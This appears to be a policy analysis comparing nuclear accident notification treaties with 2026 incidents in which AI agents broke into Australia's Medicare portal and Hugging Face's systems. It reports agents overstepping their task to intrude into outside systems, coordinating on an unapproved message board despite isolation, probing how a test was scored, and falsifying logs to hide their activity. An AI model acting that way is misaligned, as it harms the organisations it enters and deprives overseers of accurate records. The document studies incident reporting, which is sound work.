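| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
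| 11 September, 14:12 | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

TechRadar reports an 84-day delay before OpenAI's email, counting from the US date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

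Apparently nobody knew about the intrusion for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia had not noticed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check its records and work out what the agent had touched, but it could have sent a provisional warning while it checked. For four weeks, the company had a record of a weakness in a foreign government's server that the government did not know about, and anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

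OpenAI then emailed its warning to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, describing the problem as a "security vulnerability". The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody read it for 35 and a half hours. Services Australia took until the following Tuesday to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office learned of the problem nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government was largely responsible for those later delays, although a phone call to the national cyber authorities would probably have shortened them.

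The two sides also had to settle who would announce the breach first. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might do so before they were ready. When Albanese announced it, he said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

As far as is known, the Medicare intrusion did little damage and was not an AI emergency. But neither OpenAI nor Australia could have known that in June, because neither had noticed the intrusion.

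### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and made the incident public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

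VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs. Developers rely heavily on logs to find out what their agents have done, so if agents can alter the logs, a developer may sincerely tell a regulator that nothing happened.

Whether the Hugging Face intrusion crossed a border is less clear than in the Medicare case. Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris and users in most countries. A duty to warn affected states would have been easy to apply to a portal in Canberra. In the Hugging Face case, officials would first have had to decide whether a country counted as affected if some of its companies kept their models on Hugging Face's servers.

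### Which reporting duties applied

Three laws require AI developers to report some incidents, though one does not take effect until 2027. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk", and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or select people for jobs. A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the rules for models with systemic risk. The other two laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act).

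| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | The same, sorted by type of harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | Voluntary; OpenAI has signed |
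| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Authority of the member state where the incident happened | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable public authority such as the police | Applies since January 2026 |
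| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident, defined largely as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has happened | State office in the Department of Financial Services | Applies from January 2027 |
| American federal guidance of October 2026 | "Control incident" or near-miss | No binding deadline | Two federal AI centres | Voluntary |

The Medicare intrusion probably triggered none of the duties then in force. A serious incident under the AI Act involves a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Nothing like that is known to have happened in Australia, and the incident had no obvious link to Europe.

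California's threshold is also high. Most incidents that SB 53 covers involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law describes as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent in the Medicare case evaded a foreign agency's restrictions, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

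The Hugging Face incident is a closer case because of the falsified logs. SB 53 may have applied if the agents altered records that OpenAI used to monitor them. OpenAI could argue that the deception did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. The law's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would help it less, since this was a test of hacking. If OpenAI had to report the incident to California, its deadline was 4 August. SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public-records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the company sent one.

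The European code might have required a report sooner, by 25 July, if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The requirement also depends on whether the code covers the models OpenAI was testing, which the company may not have been offering to European customers.

If all these deadlines had applied to the Medicare intrusion from 12 August, when OpenAI had a record of it, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the European code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. Even under the slowest deadline, OpenAI would have had to report two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to authorities in New York, the EU or California rather than Australia. No deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because each period starts only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it.

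Australian law left the same gap. Its data breach rules mainly put duties on the organisation whose data have been exposed, in this case Services Australia. According to Information Age, the incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### The American guidance on control incidents

On 16 October the US standards institute NIST, National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency CISA published advice that fits both intrusions much better. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term the Trump administration prefers.

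The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit limits. The definition doesn't require injury or a minimum loss. An agent that is told to research medical spending and breaks into a government server has plainly gone beyond its task. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The two overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's system, as happened in both 2026 cases.

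The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an operator stopped an agent just before it entered an outside network, there would be no victim, and only the operator could report the event.

However, "uninstructed" excludes actions that an outsider caused. Suppose a criminal hides commands in a web page, and an agent reads them and attacks a hospital abroad. National Law Review says the guidance treats such actions as instructed, so the attack would not count as a control incident. The distinction helps engineers, who need to know whether the agent departed from its task by itself, but the hospital needs the same warning either way.

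Under the last three practices, operators should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should meet any existing legal duty to report to CISA, and voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to AI centres at NIST and the NSA. They should tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". Under this advice, OpenAI should have contacted Services Australia as an affected party, but the government offices that would receive its report are all American.

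### Whether any state has to tell another

The duties in the table require a company to report to a regulator, usually one in the place where the company does business. For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 73 also requires a national authority that receives a report to notify the European Commission immediately.

The closest thing to a duty between states is in a European cybersecurity law, the 2022 NIS2 directive. It requires important companies and public bodies that suffer a significant cyber incident to warn their national authority within 24 hours. When the incident concerns other member states, the authority must inform them without undue delay. If an agent broke into a German hospital group with clinics in Austria, Germany would have to tell Austria. But this would work only if the hospital group noticed the intrusion and reported it. The directive binds only EU members.

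The United States and Australia had no comparable duty to each other. SB 53 allows but does not require California to pass reports to the federal government and certain other recipients, none of which are foreign governments. Both countries are parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, under which a state "may" send another state information from its own investigations without being asked. Sharing is therefore optional, as it is for nuclear weapon accidents under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention.

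General international law might go further. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court relied on a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government that knew an agent running on its territory was inside a foreign hospital's computers might have a similar duty to warn. But states disagree about how the principle applies to computer networks, and it helps only if the government knows about the intrusion. There is no public sign that the American government knew about the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI told Australia.

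### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about some AI incidents. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the two governments had held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended when the American administration changed.

At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a new "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The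 announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

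A low trigger would bring earlier warnings, but each government would have to admit more often that its companies had lost control of their agents, and might have to reveal something about what those agents can do. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information. That seems right, since a useful warning has to identify the systems an agent has entered, and a rival could learn from the details.

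He also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Suppose a Californian company's agent enters the computers of a Chinese port and stops its cranes for an afternoon. Nobody is hurt and the losses stay well below $1 billion, so the company may have no duty to report to California. Even if it must report, it has 15 days to do so, and California need not tell Washington. The port's managers would notice at once, so Beijing could use the channel to ask about an incident that American officials had not heard of.

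According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the channel on 10 November as a direct line on which each country would warn the other of serious incidents. He did not define a serious incident. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

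Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

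The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The meeting produced political statements about AI, but no published trigger, deadline or contact point for the incident channel agreed in September.

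## Features that could carry over to AI emergencies

The table compares six nuclear events with the two AI intrusions of 2026. The Hugging Face entry uses OpenAI's first public statement about its own role, which the company made on 21 July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Reports ‘Unprecedented’ Autonomous Hack by AI Agents* (2026).

| Event | First to detect it | Time to first notice abroad | Did a duty to notify clearly apply? | Withheld or missing |
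|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Plant staff; abroad, Sweden | 66 to 69 hours | No | Time of the accident; any mention of a release |
| Goiânia, 1987 | A local doctor and a physicist, after 16 days | Soon after detection, to the IAEA | No | Nothing known |
| Krško, 2008 | Plant operators | 2.5 hours to the European Commission, 3.5 to neighbours | No | Nothing known, but some neighbours received an "exercise" form |
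| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Plant operators | 4 hours after the earthquake | Probably, by the second day | A plume forecast, unpublished for six weeks |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | Laboratories abroad | None from the country of origin | Probably not | Place, cause and quantity |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | People at the test range | No formal notice known; a public statement the same day | Probably not | What the device was |
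| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI, after 54 days | 83 days | No | The server's weakness, for 29 days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | 10 days, in a public statement | Unclear | Activity that the agents tried to hide by falsifying logs |

None of the eight cases clearly triggered a duty to notify, although Fukushima came close, so they are weak evidence of how governments behave when they plainly have such a duty. They are better evidence of what delays a warning or makes it less useful. The fastest notice concerned a harmless leak that nobody had to report. The missing information was mostly about the source, which outsiders are least able to examine. With AI, even the organisation responsible may not know for weeks that anything has happened, and the victim may never notice. India's computer emergency team reported on 15 October 2026 that AI agents had read business records at several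 Indian organisations. The organisations had not detected this and learned of it from the AI developers, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*.

### Contact points staffed at all hours

For AI, each government would name an office that answers at any hour and can reach both the national cybersecurity agency and the AI developers in its territory. Each large developer would name someone with the authority to stop an agent and preserve its logs. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for 35 and a half hours, and a staffed contact point could have prevented nearly all of that delay. It would not have shortened the 83 days before the email was sent.

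A 2026 article in *Foreign Policy*, summarised by the Iranian agency Mehr News, proposes extending the duty to companies that provide computing power. Governments and companies would have to name a person to manage each cross-border incident and give the victims technical information. In the article's hypothetical example, an agent running in a Gulf data centre attacks a French company. French officials would have little time to decide whether they faced a crime, an AI test that had escaped control or a foreign intelligence operation, and a wrong guess could lead to sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. Including computing providers is sensible because a data centre may be able to identify its customer before anyone knows which model is involved.

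Police forces have a round-the-clock network under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but only parties to the convention can use it, and only for law enforcement, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. A list of contact points for AI emergencies would need to include different offices. During the Fukushima accident, two of the Japanese bodies with the most useful information were not contact points. The new channel between the United States and China still had no publicly named staff in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

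### A first message before the cause is known

The Early Notification Convention separates a first alert from later details. This would suit AI incidents, because finding the cause may take weeks of log analysis. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Medicare intrusion and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

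OpenAI acted faster over Canada. Transluce, an AI research firm, reported that agents had tried and failed to break into a Canadian and an American government website, though it could not say with confidence that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI gave Canadian officials a preliminary briefing while it was still examining the report, according to 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026).

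A message form should allow the sender to leave the developer's name blank. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article, also proposes reporting incidents in which AI is only one of several possible causes. That would produce more false alarms, but governments could label these reports as information instead of alerts, as ECURIE's members agreed to do after Krško.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests that the form should list the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment measures and the effects. Its main example is a British government test in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or online projects in 10 of 122 runs. Nobody found any resulting harm. The evaluators had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not apply to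 ordinary products. A common form would let other countries learn from such near-misses, provided that evaluators also report how they ran the test.

### A hypothetical message about Hugging Face

The example message below adapts the eight items in Article 5 of the Early Notification Convention to AI and fills them in with public facts about the Hugging Face intrusion. Both the adapted list and the message are invented, and no government or company sent such a message. Details of the models and the scale of their activity come from Cody's *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the attempts on other companies in a 28 July update, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agent Attack Hit Other Companies* (2026).

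| Item in Article 5 | AI equivalent | Public by the end of July | Detail from later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | Time, systems entered and nature of the incident | Mid-July; Hugging Face; intrusion by AI agents with nobody directing them | 11 to 13 July; about 700 agents took part |
| Facility or activity | Developer, models and activity | OpenAI; security test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Test of hacking skills with about 1,200 agents |
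| Cause and foreseeable development | The same | OpenAI and Hugging Face investigating together | According to METR, the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored |
| Quantity, composition and height of the release | Number of agents, their abilities and the scale of their activity | Tens of thousands of actions | More than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among agents |
| Weather and water conditions | Routes by which the harm could spread | Attempts on four other companies, unnamed | Blank |
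| Results of monitoring | Findings from logs and affected systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July | Agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs |
| Protective measures outside the site | Steps that other organisations should take | Blank | Blank |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | Whether the agents are still active | Blank | OpenAI moved to contain them on 20 July |

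OpenAI would have had to fill in the blanks from its own records. The protective steps matter most to recipients, because an organisation can change its passwords or block an internet address without knowing why the agents attacked. For the same reason, METR's later findings on motive could have waited.

OpenAI could have sent the first two items on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack. Hugging Face could have sent a message even earlier, without the developer's name. The experts who drafted the nuclear conventions in 1986 dropped a requirement that countries report radioactive releases they detect. An AI agreement needs such a requirement more, because a victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does.

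### An office that confirms and relays messages

An AI relay office would authenticate and forward messages as the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre does, without having to judge whether they were true.

A relay would be most useful between governments that distrust each other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A relay could not prove that an intrusion was accidental, but a government that lied would have to tell the same lie to many countries at once, and some of them might have evidence against it.

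Just Security proposes a rapid response network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network would link institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, and would add China. The institutes would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm crossed a border. Separate notification agreements between governments could start within months and would need no new treaty body.

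The case for this proposal relies on an incident in December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people without their consent. Each country responded separately, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal. Faster notice would have changed little, because regulators already knew about the problem. The incident better supports the proposed requirement that every government receiving a notice take some minimum action. The Medicare and Indian intrusions are stronger evidence for the 24-to-48-hour exchange.

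*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, favours a system centred on the United Nations. It argues that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders, and reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD monitor behind those figures collects news reports, so part of the rise may reflect greater press interest. A United Nations system would have the advantage of including countries without a safety institute. These countries would mostly receive warnings, as parties to the Early Notification Convention without nuclear power plants do.

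### Criteria for an international warning

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would qualify immediately, before anyone had shown harm: an AI system helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numerical settings that make it work), and a developer losing control of an AI system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox.

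For other incidents, an assessor would consider how severe the harm was, whether containing it required several countries, and whether it could be reversed. Near-misses and groups of small incidents with the same root cause could also count. The assessor would then escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it.

When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, they escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. The Medicare intrusion seems to fit "loss of developer control" and so might qualify for immediate escalation, but they sent only an alert for their own loss-of-control case, a misbehaving autonomous agent.

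The criteria do not themselves exclude military incidents, but they drop any incident that existing laws exclude, and one of the three discarded incidents involved military AI targeting. The Early Notification Convention is stricter in this respect, since Article 1 covers military reactors.

### State responsibility for companies

Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention covers companies under a state's jurisdiction or control. If an AI treaty had covered them too, the United States would have had to warn Australia about OpenAI's agent, so the decision to warn would not have been OpenAI's alone.

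A government can pass on only what it knows, so a treaty of this kind would depend on domestic reporting laws at least as broad as the treaty. The United States lacks such laws. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. They add that no incident so far has clearly met the definition in California's law, or the nearly identical definitions that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed mandatory reporting of incidents that occur after a model is deployed. That might still miss the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions, since both happened during tests.

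If a developer had 72 hours to tell its own government, and that government had 48 hours to tell other countries, a foreign victim would hear within five days of the developer's discovery, compared with the 29 days that Services Australia waited.

Sometimes several countries could be responsible for reporting an AI emergency. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems while an outside firm, Irregular, was testing it, according to Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now*. In such a case, the developer, the testing firm and the data centre could be in three different countries. The occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant raises a similar problem, and the safest rule in that case is for every state with some control over the plant to report. Officials can compare duplicate warnings, but they might receive none if each government expects another to report.

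### Prepared drafts and early entry into force

Governments that wanted to draft an AI agreement now could start from existing material, as the experts of 1986 did, including the European code's reporting deadlines, the American definition of a control incident and the criteria of Gomez and colleagues. Wilkinson and colleagues call for such drafts in their paper for Chatham House and think a crisis could create a "narrow opening" for cooperation.

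The 1986 notification convention left its reporting threshold undefined, and its amendment rules have made this hard to correct. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by putting its triggers and message format in an annex that the parties can revise by an easier procedure. Because AI changes faster than reactors do, an annex would be more useful in an AI treaty than it would have been in 1986.

The Early Notification Convention needed only three parties to enter into force, and it let states apply it provisionally before it bound them. Governments could easily copy both rules in an AI treaty. But three countries with no leading AI developer could bring that treaty into force, and they would have few warnings to send. Provisional application by the United States and China would matter more than the number of parties.

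### Exercises

The simplest AI exercise would be an unannounced call to every contact point at three in the morning, as in ConvEx-1. A similar test of Services Australia's tip-off address would have shown that nobody was reading the inbox. A larger exercise could simulate an agent that spreads through servers in several countries and alters its logs, so participants would have to compare the developer's account with the victims' records. The organisers should publish the response times.

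Exercises can also test rules before governments adopt them. Gomez and colleagues worked through their ten incidents on paper and asked at each step what evidence was available. They found that the criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but were hard to apply to harm that builds up from many small incidents. Negotiators in 1986 had no such test of the phrase "radiological safety significance".

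### Cost, immunity and confidentiality

Help in an AI emergency would probably consist of specialists working on a victim's computers, on site or from abroad. If a foreign team deleted a patient database while removing an AI agent from a hospital's network, the hospital could sue. The team might also have broken local computer-crime law if nobody with authority had let it in. An agreement modelled on the Assistance Convention would settle permission, costs and claims in advance. The requesting government would direct the work, and each country would register its teams and their financial terms, as in RANET.

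The Assistance Convention's immunity for outsiders who come to help would need careful adapting, because in an AI emergency the most useful helper may be the developer whose agent caused the damage. Immunity should cover what the developer's engineers do while helping, but not the agent's original intrusion.

Confidentiality matters because a warning may describe a weakness that criminals could use. But secrecy could do harm, as Argentina's expert feared in 1986. For example, it could keep a hospital from warning others with the same software. Secrecy could end once the affected organisations had repaired the weakness. Until then, contact points could share the details with anyone who needed them for repairs.

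### Stricter regional and bilateral layers

The European Union could add an AI version of the ECURIE rule that requires a report whenever a developer or government takes emergency action, such as shutting down a model or telling organisations to disconnect. OpenAI would have triggered this requirement on 20 July, when it moved to contain its agents, regardless of the damage. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They write that it is still unclear whether the present rules required OpenAI to report, because the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, is not binding.

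A bilateral agreement can also cover matters that a general treaty would leave out. An article in Lawfare proposes an American-Chinese hotline that would cover military accidents, such as an autonomous American system losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. It also gives the example of China calling about a third country's AI system that has begun to accumulate resources and probe critical infrastructure. The Early Notification Convention has no procedure for one state to warn about another state's accident.

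Political disputes can interrupt bilateral lines, however. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A multilateral agreement would keep a basic duty to notify in place during such a dispute, as the Early Notification Convention will for Ukraine and Belarus.

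### Whether an AI disaster would bring a quick treaty

Chernobyl led to two treaties in five months, and some writers expect an AI disaster to have a similar effect. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, examined what followed several other "warning shots" (events that make a future danger seem real). It found five conditions that seem to favour an international agreement: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm in several countries, compatible political interests and a ready solution.

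Most of its cases did not lead to a quick treaty. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and produced no treaty. Fukushima led to a non-binding plan. Scientists first described the threat to the ozone layer in 1974, but governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol until 1987, after the discovery of the ozone hole and the development of profitable substitutes for the chemicals responsible. The pandemic agreement that followed COVID-19 took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States did not join.

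AI meets some of the five conditions. The source of the Hugging Face intrusion was known within about a week because OpenAI searched its own records and admitted its part, though Transluce could not trace the Canadian attempts as firmly. The United States and China have agreed to talk. But AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which already had experts, guidelines and members from both Cold War blocs when the reactor exploded. The Option Space considers this the main reason the 1986 treaties came so fast.

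The evidence for the five conditions is thin, by the newsletter's own account. The conditions overlap, and the newsletter drew them from the same few cases it uses to illustrate them. The ruthenium cloud of 2017 is a small independent check. The IAEA existed and the cloud crossed many borders, but its source was disputed and the harm was negligible. The treaty did not change, which fits the theory, but the negligible harm alone would be enough to explain that.

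The AI incidents of 2026 have not had Chernobyl's effect so far. A *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that they were too remote from most people's lives and did too little damage to create lasting pressure for oversight. By the end of November, more than four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, governments had produced voluntary guidance and a bilateral channel with no published terms. In 1986, experts finished drafting both nuclear conventions less than four months after the accident.

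Three Mile Island may be the closer comparison. After that accident, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and operators worldwide copied it after Chernobyl. Responses to smaller AI incidents could similarly produce contact lists, message forms and tested procedures that a later treaty could adopt. A worse disaster would give governments a stronger reason to sign a treaty, but without a text ready they would probably settle for whatever they could agree on quickly.

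## Features that could not carry over, or only with changes

### Evidence when there is no plume

Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident, and European laboratories could trace the 2017 ruthenium release, because radioactive material drifted into air they were sampling. An AI incident sends no material across a border for a neighbour to collect this way. Most of the evidence stays in the developer's logs, which often include an agent's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) describes these records as the focus of the investigations into OpenAI's agents. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent report on the incident, went through tens of thousands of the agents' messages and chain-of-thought records. Hugging Face could see from its own servers what the agents had done there, but probably not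 why.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without its "epistemic foundation", meaning its basis for knowing what is happening. A notification treaty for AI would have the same problem. If a government hides a large radioactive release, neighbouring countries can still detect it with air filters, whereas a hidden AI incident may be known only to people who have seen the logs.

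Other organisations hold some traces. A victim's servers record what entered them, a cloud provider knows which customer rented a machine, and outside evaluators sometimes notice what the developer missed. Hugging Face and Transluce both found agents' activity this way. But these traces are harder to combine than air samples, because they are scattered over private servers that someone has to think of searching, whereas in 2017 hundreds of filters sampled the same radioactive cloud. Some victims notice nothing, as in India, and the traces may not identify the developer.

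*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses the physical evidence that training the largest models leaves. Such training takes huge data centres, and Belfield expected a single run to use about 5 gigawatts by 2030 if trends continued. He describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too late may be busy with unreported training. This could expose a secret training run but not an agent breaking into a hospital's computers, because the agent needs far less hardware and its activity looks from outside like any other customer's work.

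Unlike the nuclear conventions, an AI agreement would therefore need to require developers and cloud providers to keep their logs and show them to an outside investigator. Ortega would also give a government agency extensive access to the model, including some access to its internal workings. He notes that researchers cannot yet reliably explain a model's output from those workings, so the investigator might learn what an agent did but not why.

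### Thresholds without a becquerel or a sievert

The 1986 notification convention leaves "radiological safety significance" undefined, although the experts negotiating it could have set a limit in becquerels or sieverts. Negotiators of an AI treaty have no such unit. If the treaty required notice of "significant" harm and left the judgement to the reporting state, other governments would struggle to show afterwards that the state had judged wrongly, whereas after a radioactive release they can at least estimate the dose.

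Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem when they graded incidents on a five-level scale. Grok's output of thousands of sexualised images an hour did not reach level 4, "severe", in any single category of harm, though regulators treated the case as severe. The scale could not add up moderate harm across several categories. Psychological harm from chatbots caused the same difficulty. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

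Slow harm has no clear beginning or end and is always international, so a treaty trigger based on cross-border effects would be met either always or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. This seems sensible, but an emergency treaty can leave most slow harm to other rules.

For sudden incidents, negotiators could use several measures instead of one unit, as the European Union does in its rules for computer failures at financial firms. Its thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, two affected member states and losses of €100,000. These thresholds are easy to check, but the Medicare intrusion would probably have met none of them, except perhaps the one for losses.

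Another approach is to base the trigger for notification on what a model can do. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the European code of practice calls for developers to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities. A treaty could require notice whenever a top-tier model escaped its developer's control, regardless of the damage.

Ortega would require developers to report events that weaken the safety claims they made about a model. Before releasing the model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable danger. Suppose the developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. If an amateur then does so with the model's help, the developer would have 24 hours to report the event. This trigger doesn't require anyone to measure harm, but a developer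 would have less to report if it made fewer claims.

A list of reportable events depends much less on the developer's judgement, particularly if it includes events whose harm occurs out of the developer's sight. When thieves copy a model's weights, for example, the developer sees the theft but not what the thieves do next. California's SB 53 nevertheless requires developers to report such a theft only if it causes death, injury or property damage. The Early Notification Convention is better on this point because it also covers releases that are likely but have not yet happened.

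### States that "may be affected"

After a nuclear accident, a meteorologist can tell a government which countries lie downwind. Where an AI incident spreads depends on who uses the same software, which the developer may not know. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely downloadable American model. If the model has a dangerous fault, the American developer has no customer list to help it work out which countries to warn.

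A developer that runs the model on its own servers is better placed to identify the states at risk, because it can see which addresses an agent contacted and where its customers are, although a French company's data may be stored on a server in Ireland. The workable rule would be to call known victims directly and send everyone else a general notice through a relay office. The Early Notification Convention already has the IAEA pass notifications to all parties, so the main change is that an AI agreement could not rely on the sender to identify the states at risk.

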